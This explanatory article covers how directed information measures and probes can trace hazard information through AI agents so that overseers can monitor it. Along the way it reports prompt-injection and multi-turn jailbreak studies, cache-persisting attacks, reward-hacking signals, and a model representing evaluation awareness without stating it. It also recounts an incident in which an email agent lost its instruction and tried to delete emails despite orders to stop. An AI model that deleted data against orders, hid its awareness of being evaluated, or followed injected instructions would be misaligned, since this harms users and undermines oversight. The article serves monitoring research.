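# Tracing safety-relevant state inside AI agents with directed information flow measures

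## What it means for an agent to carry hazard information

An AI agent is a program that works in steps: it receives an observation, picks an action, and then receives the result. It observes many hazards only once and has to act on them later. For example, a warehouse robot passes a spill at the start of an aisle and has to brake for it on the way back, or an email assistant is told to delete nothing and reaches the messages in question an hour later. To act safely at the later step, the agent has to carry the information forward. To check that it does, a researcher has to find the units that carry it. A unit is any internal component whose activity can be recorded, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of a network's activations. One way to search for these units is with directed information flow measures, which are statistics that use recordings of two changing quantities to estimate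 how much the past of one helps predict the future of the other. Transfer entropy, for instance, is the information that a source's past gives about a target's next value beyond what the target's own past gives.

### How agents remember

An agent usually observes only part of its situation, a condition called partial observability. If every observation showed the whole situation, the agent could do without memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) derives the need for memory from partial observability: a single observation rarely contains enough to choose well, so the agent must compress its observation history into something sufficient for selecting an action.

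A recurrent agent carries hazard information in a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that the network rewrites at every step from the new observation and the old list. This update is h_t = f(o_t, h_{t−1}), the one-step case of the general memory model in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025). The action at step t depends on h_t. A danger visible only at step 1 can therefore affect the action at step 10 only if some trace of it survives nine rewrites, unless the agent has meanwhile changed its environment. Space in the list is also limited, and hazard information has to share it with everything else worth remembering.

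Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have no such list to overwrite. A transformer takes in tokens, which are short strings of text, and turns each into a long vector. *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes the residual stream as the line that carries information from the input token to the scores for the next token. Components called attention heads add information from the vectors of earlier tokens. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) contrasts recurrent networks with transformers, which use a fixed window of past inputs. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the loop in which agents built on language models run. The model reasons over the conversation so far, calls a tool, and appends the result to the context, which serves as its working state. A hazard from step 1 stays in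 the context as text, so an attention head can retrieve it at step 10 even though no unit held it in between.

When the context grows long, however, the software replaces the text with a summary, a step known as compaction, and details are lost. In tests of four frontier models on long tasks, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. This problem affected Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, who had told an email agent to suggest deletions but take no action until told to. The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in Yue's words, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, "it lost my original instruction". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent then tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

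### Why overseers look inside

A person can check whether a summary has dropped a rule by reading it, but a fact that fades from a network's activations leaves no readable record. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Outputs may reveal less over time. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes monitors that read internal activations more urgent. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

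An overseer who knew which units held information about a past hazard could monitor them and intervene if that information faded before the agent acted. After an accident, the overseer could also determine whether the agent had never registered the hazard, had registered it but lost the information, or had retained it and gone ahead anyway, since each failure needs a different repair.

Some tools already read internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a model to translate activations into readable text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was under evaluation without stating this in its output. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes monitors that keep their own running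 state across long agent sessions. Both methods read what the activations contain. Tracing which unit passed that content to which is a separate task that directed measures could perform.

### Encoding, retaining, passing on, using

Saying that a unit carries hazard information combines four claims: that the unit encodes the hazard, that it retains this information, that it passes the information on, and that the agent uses it in the later action. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a difference in the unit's activity between episodes with and without a hazard does not by itself establish all four.

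Encoding is the easiest to show. The researcher records the unit's activity at one moment in many episodes, labels each episode by whether a hazard occurred, and tests whether the activity predicts the label, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A probe that succeeds on new episodes shows that the information is present, but little else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be "leftover" from earlier processing and that no later computation uses it.

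To show that a unit retains hazard information, one has to find the information there at every later step and rule out that something else keeps supplying it. Recordings can fail badly at the second task. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, placed two agents in a T-shaped maze where a patch of grass or sand at the start showed which way to turn at the end. One agent had internal memory and the other had none, yet both turned correctly in at least 97% of runs. The agent without memory walked along a different wall for each cue, so its position recorded which way to turn. When the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall midway, the one with memory still turned correctly in 99.6% of runs, while the one without memory fell to 10.7% after one cue and 0.4% after the other. A language agent's context can likewise store information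 while the network's own units hold nothing from step to step.

For one unit to pass hazard information to another, the receiver's state must depend on the sender's earlier state, with a plausible delay between them. Directed measures provide the first evidence of this by testing whether the sender's past improves a prediction of the receiver's state. Stronger evidence comes from changing the sender's state and checking whether the receiver's state changes accordingly.

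Overseers mostly care whether an agent uses hazard information, and this is where probes mislead most. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied tool-using language agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in emails and other material the agent reads. Sinha trained a probe on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the obvious way, by contrasting runs that ended in an unsafe action with all other runs. The probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). It separated attacked runs that stayed safe from clean runs perfectly, with a score of 1.000. But when its readings before the action were used to predict which attacked runs would turn unsafe, it scored only 0.672. The activations clearly encoded the hazard, but the probe's score revealed little about what the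 agent would do with it. A probe trained only on attacked runs did better, at 0.853, but a simple classifier of the visible text reached 0.855, so even the better figure is no evidence that the agent's decision depended on what the probe had found.

In earlier language research, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties that the models could not use for their task. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, likewise warns that it is far from obvious what a successful probe implies. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) similarly found that an internal signal of reward hacking, meaning gaming the score instead of doing the task, persisted in agents through multi-step episodes, but that the risk of any given action also depended on the model's uncertainty and on what the environment allowed. *Mechanistic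 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing or altering the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x), it is

Ent(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

(Textbooks usually write H(X), but H means something else below.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict.

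Mutual information measures how much two variables reveal about each other:

I(X;Y) = Ent(X) + Ent(Y) − Ent(X,Y),

where Ent(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a clerk's note of the result. If the clerk never errs, the pair holds no more uncertainty than the toss alone, and I(X;Y) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the clerk guesses without looking, the pair holds 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. A clerk who errs one time in ten leaves 0.53 bits. The formula treats X and Y alike, so it has no direction, a point that Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, make when they use it to study how neurons relay information from a network's input to its output.

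Conditional mutual information is what X and Y share once a third variable Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = Ent(X,Z) + Ent(Y,Z) − Ent(X,Y,Z) − Ent(Z).

Knowing Z can remove or create shared information between two variables. If two clerks accurately record the same fair coin toss, the first record shares 1 bit with the coin, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the second record. If instead two fair coins are tossed independently and Z records only whether they differ, neither coin alone reveals anything about the other. Anyone who knows Z can work out one coin from the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information in which Z is the target's own past, and conditioning on that past makes the measure directional.

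### Watching and intervening

All these numbers come from recordings. The probability P(X = x | Y = y) describes the episodes in which Y happened to equal y. An intervention instead sets Y to y, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it, and the resulting probability is written P(X = x | do(Y = y)). The two can differ. In another maze, Déletang and colleagues trained an agent where each type of floor always came with the reward on the same side. When the reward was on the left, the agent went left with probability 0.996. Once the experimenters placed the reward independently of the floor, the figure dropped to 0.536, because the agent had been following the floor. A second agent, trained on every combination of floor type and reward side, was indistinguishable from the first in the original recordings but stayed at 0.996 under the intervention.

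The direction of influence raises the same difficulty. The team also simulated two figures, blue and red, that stepped left or right at the same moment, with one leading and the other usually imitating. From observation alone, the probability that blue was the leader was exactly 0.5. It rose to 0.823 after the experimenters forced red to the left and saw blue go right. If the imitator had lagged by a step, the recordings would have contained the kind of clue that directed measures depend on. Such a lag can still mislead, because an unseen third party that signals to one figure before the other produces the same lag.

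Patching is the equivalent, inside a network, of forcing red to the left. The researcher replaces a unit's activity with a chosen value during a run and measures what changes downstream. Each patch tests one choice of unit, step and value, whereas a single set of recordings covers every pair of units, which is the main argument for analysing recordings before patching. The effects of an intervention can also be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues recall that briefly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, although birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The immediate effect partly reflected disturbance elsewhere in the circuit.

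### A toy agent

The claims are easier to distinguish in an agent whose wiring is known, such as an invented vehicle that drives for ten steps. Only at step 1, it receives a hazard bit H, which is equally likely to be 1 (danger) or 0 (no danger). The vehicle has six units, which are all 0 before the episode begins. The operation xor gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

- A stores H at step 1 and keeps it by copying itself: A₁ = H, then A_t = A_{t−1}.
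- D follows the same rule as A, but nothing reads it.
- B copies A one step late: B_t = A_{t−1}.
- E stores a random bit at step 1, a fair coin toss unrelated to H, and keeps it.
- F stores H xor E at step 1 and keeps it.
- G, an alarm unit, computes E xor F one step late: G_t = E_{t−1} xor F_{t−1}.

The vehicle brakes at step 10 if B is 1 at that step, regardless of G. Two random bits give four equally likely episodes, and the one with H = 1 and E = 1 runs as follows.

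| Step | Hazard input | A | D | B | E | F | G | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | drive |
| 2 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | drive |
| 3 to 9 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | drive |
| 10 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | brake |

A satisfies all four claims. D encodes and retains the hazard just as well, but the vehicle would drive identically without it. Hintze and Adami allow that a network may contain inert neurons like this, which copy the state of a neuron that does relay information. They suspect that such neurons are more common in recurrent networks than in the simple ones they tested.

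From step 2 onward, an observer can read the hazard from B, but B retains nothing because it copies A at every step. If A is set to 0 at step 5, B becomes 0 at step 6, and the vehicle never brakes after that.

E is a fair coin toss unrelated to the hazard H. F mixes H with that toss, which yields another fair coin, so F alone also reveals nothing about H. Together, E and F determine H exactly, and G recovers it from them. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats extractability as necessary, though not sufficient, for a model to use a property. That holds for a whole representation, but applying it to single units would rule out both E and F, even though they are G's only source of information about H.

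## Choosing the units and the time step

The toy vehicle has six labelled units and one clock. A trained agent has far more internal quantities and several possible clocks, so a researcher must first choose which quantities to record, how often to read them, and what counts as their past. A directed measure can find a carrier only if the researcher recorded it. With the wrong clock, the order of operations within one calculation can also look like memory.

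### Where an agent can keep state

Déletang and colleagues model an agent and its environment as two coupled systems. The agent's memory, m_t, updates like a recurrent hidden state. Depending on the agent, m may be a recurrent network's state, a transformer's cache or the text in its context. The environment's state, w_t, depends on w_{t−1} and the agent's last action. Hazard information can therefore persist in either m or w.

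Many recurrent agents use LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which keep a cell state alongside the hidden state. Learned gates control how much of the cell state each update erases, so information can survive there for many steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probed a game-playing agent whose cell state forms a grid aligned with the squares of the game. A probe that read a 7×7 patch of the cell state did little better than one that read a single position, whereas a baseline probe of the raw observation gained much more from the wider view. The agent apparently keeps facts about a square at that square's position, so single grid positions would be sensible units. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the recordings must come from coherent trajectories that the agent could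 experience, which rules out feeding it isolated observations in any order.

A transformer computes a key and a value for every token at every layer. An attention head compares the current token with the stored keys and blends the values whose keys match. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), software caches keys and values because the model would otherwise have to recompute them for all previous tokens at every step. Normally the cache contains no information beyond the text, since running the same text again without it produces the same keys and values. But if software edits the context and keeps the cache, the cache may no longer match the text. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) shows that cached keys and values can outlast the input that produced them. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) notes that the popular server program llama.cpp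 retains caches across requests and reuses whatever matches the start of the new request. A researcher therefore needs to know how the software treats the cache before attributing a persistent effect to the text.

A cached entry normally stays the same once written, so recording it over later tokens gives a constant time series. The entry affects the agent only when a head attends to it, so it is better to record the head's output.

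Text in the context can state a hazard plainly, but compaction may delete it and a long context may bury it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm whose safety constraint appears near the start of a conversation that has grown to tens of thousands of tokens by the time the arm nears the obstacle. The system therefore stores the obstacle's outline in software outside the context, and planning tools use it whenever the agent decides on a motion. The network in such a system does not need to retain information about the hazard, and a search among its units would find that information arriving anew from a tool.

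The environment is the easiest place to overlook when looking for where an agent's state is stored. In the T-maze described earlier, one agent had LSTM layers and the other was a convolutional network with no memory layer. Both could see only one tile around themselves. After a grass cue, the LSTM agent was on the left side midway with probability 0.984, and the convolutional agent with probability 0.991. Each agent's position carried information about the cue, so ordinary runs could not show which agent depended on its position.

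Déletang and colleagues drew the possible influences between the floor type F, the midway position P and the final turn T as arrows. In an agent that relies on position, F affects T only through P (F → P → T), while internal memory adds a direct arrow F → T. Pushing the agent to the opposite wall sets P regardless of F, which removes the arrow from F to P. Any remaining link between F and T must then run through internal memory, and only the agent with LSTM layers kept such a link. Someone tracing a hazard should therefore record the agent's position and observations as well as its units, and treat them as possible carriers of information too.

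### Four clocks

What "past" means in a directed measure depends on what moves the clock forward.

| Clock | One tick | Past of a unit | What a delayed effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent update | One rewrite of the hidden state | Its values before earlier rewrites | State may have persisted, unless the input supplied it again |
| Token position | One more token | Activations at earlier tokens | Earlier text affected later processing |
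| Layer depth | One more layer | Shallower layers at the same token | One stage of a calculation fed another |
| Environment step or turn | One action and its result | Readings from earlier steps or turns | Information crossed a step, through any storage place |

For the toy vehicle, each time step is one recurrent update, which is also one step of the environment. Some other recurrent agents update their state several times before each action.

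When the time step is one token, the way a researcher reads the units can make a network seem to retain information when it doesn't. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks a reasoning model's hidden states across generated tokens to forecast its final output. One of its readings at token t is the largest value each quantity has reached so far, max(z₁, …, z_t). This running maximum is useful for forecasting, but a spike at token 3 could still set the reading at token 300 even if the network had retained nothing. A directed measure needs the separate values z₁, z₂ and so on.

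Layer depth is the most misleading choice of time step for questions about memory. Barham's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy*, proposes mapping information flows between transformer components with transfer entropy, an approach that draws on neuroscience. Any such map needs a definition of "past". If layer depth defines it, the past of a unit in layer 20 is what the shallower layers computed for the same token. Layer 19 does finish before layer 20 starts, but both run within one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces one token. Strong flow from layer 10 to layer 20 therefore shows that one stage of the calculation fed another, but not that anything persisted from one agent step to the next. An agent could show the same flow on the token where it encountered a hazard and then immediately forget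 the hazard.

On the turn clock, one tick may contain hundreds of tokens, so the researcher has to choose which token to read, and the choice can change the result. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, probed agents for signs that they had just read an attacker's instruction. In the two models where they compared positions, the signal was strongest near the marker that opens the agent's reply. It could persist after the model's reasoning but weakened once the model had written its tool call. If a researcher reads from different positions in successive turns, information could therefore appear to fade between turns when only the reading position has changed.

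Turns also need to be counted from the start of the run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, warn against checkpoints such as "halfway through the run", because nobody knows the halfway point until the run has ended. A reading taken there adds information about the future to data that should cover only the past.

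### What the wiring already settles

Neuroscientists often use directed measures to find out which cells or regions influence which. In an artificial network, the code already specifies every connection and its direction. The toy vehicle's six units form 30 ordered pairs, but only three have a connection: A to B, E to G and F to G. Units A and D hold the same value at every step, so the past of D predicts B exactly as well as the past of A does. Recordings alone therefore can't show which of the two influences B, but the code shows that it is A, because D has no connection to B.

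A transformer's wiring imposes a stricter order. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, and within a pass deeper layers cannot affect shallower ones. An attention head in layer 21 takes as input what layer 20 produced at earlier tokens, so information moves up at least one layer each time it passes to a later token. In a 64-layer network it can make at most 64 such moves. After that, it can go further only through a generated token, which re-enters the network at the bottom.

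If a directed measure reports influence from layer 30 at one token on layer 10 at the next, either the generated token carried the information or the result is spurious. Unlike in a recurrent network, a unit's own previous value is not one of its inputs. Including the unit's past in the calculation is still a useful statistical control, but it does not correspond to a connection that carries the unit's value forward.

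In large networks, the wiring rules out much less. A fully connected recurrent layer with 128 units has 16,256 ordered pairs, all of them connected. An analyst still has to find how strongly each connection matters in the episodes of interest and what information it carries. The weights alone don't show this, because a connection with a large weight transmits no information if its sender never changes, and attention heads recompute which tokens to read for each input. Even a strong flow may be unrelated to the hazard. In recurrent networks, information can also move between nodes, so a unit that appears to lose information may have passed it to another unit.

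### Neurons, heads, features and directions

Recording everything is rarely practical. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) recorded 5,120 numbers at each of 65 points through the depth of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent. That is 332,800 numbers per token, which form about 110 billion ordered pairs. The model's architecture rules out only about half of these pairs.

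Single neurons are useful units because their connections are explicit in the weights. However, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single fact may be spread over many neurons. In the toy vehicle, for example, the hazard is spread over E and F.

Attention heads are natural units for the token clock, since in a standard transformer only they move information between tokens. But a behaviour may depend on many heads. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied a web agent that tried to use nonexistent page elements in 32.6% of 2,071 actions. They amplified some heads and dampened some feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Targeting the ten heads with the largest individual effects corrected at most 4.5% of the bad actions. Amplifying every head in layer 22 did best, but it corrected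 only 8.9% and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. For a behaviour like this, a group of heads is probably a better unit than a single head.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features, each ideally standing for one concept. If one feature tracks spills in aisles, its activity is easy to follow over time. However, Aghzal and colleagues point out that the features reflect whatever was common in the autoencoder's training text. They may miss concepts such as goal tracking or tool selection, which arise when an agent interacts with an environment. An agent may therefore represent a hazard even if the autoencoder has no feature for it.

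A probe direction is a list of weights w, and its activity at time t is the weighted sum s_t = w·h_t, where h_t is the activation vector. This gives a single series designed to track the hazard, which the other units may not do. The series also reflects any other differences between the labelled groups used to fit the direction. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, derived harmfulness directions from conversations produced by three attack methods. The directions separated harmful from benign conversations about equally well, but the cosine similarity between them was only low to moderate. A direction fitted to one kind of hazard may therefore miss another.

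Directions can also overlap. If activations vary independently and equally along every axis, the correlation between two weighted sums equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. Two directions 60 degrees apart then have a correlation of 0.5 at the same instant, even if neither influences the other, while any two separate neurons would have a correlation of zero. Linear probes also cannot compute xor, so in the toy vehicle, a probe given both E and F can classify at most three of their four combinations correctly.

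### What recent agents reveal

Sun and Kazakov come close to tracing what an agent carries forward. Their agent handled customer requests for a simulated shop by calling tools. They drew an arrow from call i to call j whenever a piece of text from i's output reappeared in j's input, as when a user lookup supplies the customer number for an order lookup. A linear probe received the activations at both calls and predicted whether the arrow existed. Over 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.869, compared with at most 0.565 when the labels were shuffled.

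The order of the calls alone could produce much of that score. Using only five numbers that describe the positions of the two calls gave a score of 0.792, so the activations added about 0.08. On another benchmark, where the model wrote its whole plan at once, position alone gave 0.891 for indirect dependencies and the activations added nothing. Any search for hazard carriers needs the same comparison, since many quantities in an agent change only with the step number.

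The pair also tested what the probe was responding to. Replacing one identifier in a tool's output with another valid one barely changed the dependencies the probe predicted (0.06 standard deviations), while replacing a tool's response with an empty result changed them a lot (0.87 standard deviations). The probe apparently tracked which call depended on which, rather than the value that passed between them. The identifier result is weaker evidence, because only 32 of 120 replacements affected a field that a later call would have used. When they patched activations at the earlier call, the probe's later reading moved slightly but the agent's next tool call never changed.

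Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, examined state stored in a different place, the text of the context. The agents kept written records of reasons, memories and constraints. Jia changed one record at a time and checked whether the agent, choosing from six permitted responses, switched to the response the change called for. Irrelevant changes were supposed to have no effect. The main test produced 57,816 scored records across seven datasets, and in every dataset agents with structured records outperformed a control whose choices were highly random. In a stricter test with a Qwen2.5 model, removing only the decisive field cut accuracy from 0.998 to 0.037.

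Two other models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max, chose correctly every time when they saw only the decisive field, but that field contained the code for the action, which made the choice easier. When Jia substituted a field from a different event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it in 95.8% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53.3%. Written state can evidently control an action even when it comes from the wrong event. Jia intervened only on text and makes no claim about internal mechanisms. For an agent like this, a trace of the hazard would have to begin with the units that read the decisive field.

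Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, used the environment clock. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to act in two text-based simulations, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). At each step they sampled several continuations of the episode and averaged the final rewards. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn this average into a label of success or failure, with at most a 10% chance of error in either direction. They then trained a linear probe for every layer and step to predict the label from the activations at the last token.

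Between steps 2 and 10, the reported probes were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task and 60% to 95% accurate in ALFWorld. At step 7 in ScienceWorld, probes on the four layers scored either 83% or 92%, which would fit a test set of about a dozen cases, so small differences mean little. Pushing the activations toward success at step 3 raised the agent's accuracy by 1.1%.

Each step had its own probe, so the direction at step 3 may differ from the direction at step 8. A series built from these readings would not be a recording of one unit. The results show that activations at each step contain information about likely success, but they do not show that any unit carries this information from one step to the next.

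Probes for failure can also score well by detecting how hard the task is, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. Giving every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, yields an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs but 0.500 within either task, no better than guessing. On a large collection of runs, this kind of score reached 0.945 overall and again 0.500 within tasks. Early in a run, monitors, including probes of hidden states, mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks, although some improved later.

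High scores in other studies need checking for this reason. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that a failure probe on a small shopping agent improved from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports 0.989 for predicting failure three steps ahead in ALFWorld, and at least 0.939 after removing all linear information about the step number, which rules out a simple step counter. But the agent's activations also revealed which task it was doing, with 83.4% balanced accuracy, so the probe may have partly learned which tasks are hard. The same problem can affect a search for hazard carriers if hazards occur mainly in certain tasks. Comparing episodes of the same task with and without the hazard avoids this.

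### Hazards across turns

Few published studies test whether an agent's units retain information about a hazard once it is out of view. Aghzal and colleagues describe interpretability work on agents in general as scarce and mostly limited to toy or static settings. Research on injected instructions has grown quickly in 2026, but in most of it researchers test whether the agent is currently looking at an attack.

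Dong and colleagues tested probes on eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions absent from training. They labeled a moment positive only if the most recent tool result contained an attack. An agent that read a poisoned email three turns ago and is now reading a harmless calendar entry is therefore labeled negative, so the training discourages a probe from responding to any lasting trace of the earlier attack.

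Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that seven numbers describing conversation position and text length were enough to score 0.91 to 0.98 on this kind of test, without any access to the model. They then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same step in a run of the same task without the injection. Probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins in familiar applications. Adding twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced this to 17%. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents that operate a computer through screenshots.

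Clean twins could also be used to test whether an agent retains a trace of an earlier attack. Kale and Vishwanath give the negative label both to moments after an injection, when an attacked agent reads ordinary material, and to moments from clean runs. The test would compare these two groups at matching positions. The researcher would still have to rule out changes in the agent's own text and in the environment as explanations for any difference, since an attacked agent may already have acted differently.

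Husieva and Alvarez followed harmful conversations over more turns, examining the hidden states of three open models at early, middle and late stages of attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Harmful and benign conversations generally became easier to tell apart as the attack progressed, and removing the earlier messages generally made them harder to tell apart. Because earlier messages normally stay in the context, each turn's activations may reflect a fresh reading of them. Later messages may also be more openly harmful, which could explain why the conversations became easier to tell apart. The study makes no causal claims.

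Evidence on refusal is thinner. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless exchange before a harmful request and found that an internal refusal signal crossed its threshold in 89.5% of cases, compared with 93.0% without the exchange. The harmful request was still the latest message, so this measures robustness to added context. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates in single-turn and multi-turn tests of eight models. The rates differed by 0.063 on average, in no consistent direction, but they measure behaviour rather than internal state.

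Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, intervened inside agents that had read injected instructions. Edits at the injected text or just before the action reduced attack success, while edits at random positions had little effect. In longer runs of a Qwen model, edits at a single position became less effective at later layers, but repeated edits and edits across the whole injected passage still reduced attack success. A single token at a single layer may therefore be too small a unit for tracing a hazard that an agent met many tokens earlier.

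## Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information

Once the units and the clock are chosen, each unit's recordings form a time series. Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information each assign a number to the directed influence of one series, the source, on another, the target. All three compare a prediction of the target's next value from its own past with a prediction that also uses the source's past. They differ in how they score the improvement and how they treat time.

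### Granger's two regressions

The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed the comparison, and in 1969 the economist Clive Granger put it in the form of linear regressions. Let X be the source and Y the target. The restricted regression predicts Y from its own last p values:

Y_t = c + a₁Y_{t−1} + … + a_pY_{t−p} + e_t.

The full regression adds the last q values of X:

Y_t = c′ + a′₁Y_{t−1} + … + a′_pY_{t−p} + b₁X_{t−1} + … + b_qX_{t−q} + e′_t.

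The terms e_t and e′_t are the prediction errors, and Granger causality is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

GC(X→Y) = ln[var(e_t) / var(e′_t)].

If the past of X does not improve the prediction, the error variances are equal and the measure is zero. If it cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, the measure is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Other units, Z, may explain the improvement, so the conditional version, GC(X→Y|Z), adds their past to both regressions. The target can also be a group of units, such as all the outputs of one attention head. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) handle groups in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* by replacing each variance with the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix. They also caution that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

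The formula suits noisy, continuous quantities better than exact bits, as the toy vehicle shows. At step 2, unit B takes the value that A held at step 1, which is the hazard bit H. B's own past is 0 in every episode, so the restricted regression can only predict the average, ½, with an error variance of ¼. Adding A makes the prediction perfect, so the full regression's error variance is zero and the ratio is infinite. From step 3 onward, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined.

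### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy does not have this problem, because it measures the uncertainty that the source removes. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), started from the probabilities of the target's next value given its last k values, written y^(k). If the source has no influence, adding its last l values, x^(l), leaves these probabilities unchanged. Transfer entropy is the average departure from that case:

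T(X→Y) = Σ p(y_t, y^(k), x^(l)) log₂ [p(y_t | y^(k), x^(l)) / p(y_t | y^(k))],

where the sum runs over every combination of values. This is the conditional mutual information

T(X→Y) = I(Y_t; past of X | past of Y).

Schreiber's simulations of chains of simple equations, in which each site influenced only the next, illustrate why the conditioning matters. In one setting, the sites settled into a repeating pattern, and neighbouring sites shared 1 bit of mutual information. The transfer entropy was zero because no new information passed between them. In another simulation, with weak coupling, the time-delayed mutual information was zero, but the transfer entropy was positive in the direction of the coupling and zero in reverse.

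For A and B in the toy vehicle, transfer entropy at step t is what A_{t−1} reveals about B_t to someone who already knows B's past. At step 2 that past is always 0 and tells the observer nothing. B₂ equals A₁, a fair coin toss, so

T(A→B) = I(B₂; A₁ | B₁) = 1 bit.

At step 3, B's past already contains H. B₃ is also H, so A provides no further information about it and the transfer entropy is 0 bits. It stays at 0 through step 10, even though B still copies A at every step. Transfer entropy therefore detects when B receives the hazard information, but not B's continuing dependence on A, which keeps the information there.

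*Bits from brains for biologically inspired computing* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2015) illustrates the same effect with a cracked record. While an unfamiliar record plays normally, the sound carries new information to the listener's auditory nerves. If a crack makes the needle repeat one passage, the neural activity soon becomes predictable from its own past and the transfer entropy drops to zero, even though the needle still produces the sound as before.

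If the history length k is too short, the measure can count information that the target already held as information from the source. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) therefore generally recommends taking the limit as k goes to infinity to measure transfer.

Transfer entropy is an average, but each logarithm in the sum is also meaningful on its own. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) uses these local values to show where and when transfer occurs, and *Local Granger Causality* (2020) derives the counterpart for Gaussian processes. Suppose B miscopied A at step 2 in one episode out of ten. A correct copy would score log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits and a wrong one log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits, for an average of 0.53. The negative value means A's past would have misled anyone predicting B. After an accident,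 an investigator could look for such values in the episode that went wrong, although estimating the probabilities would still take many episodes.

### When the two measures agree

Barnett and colleagues proved that Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every combination of them follows a multivariate bell curve. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, as ½ log₂(2πe × variance). The entropy that the source removes is therefore

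T(X→Y) = ½ log₂[var(e_t) / var(e′_t)].

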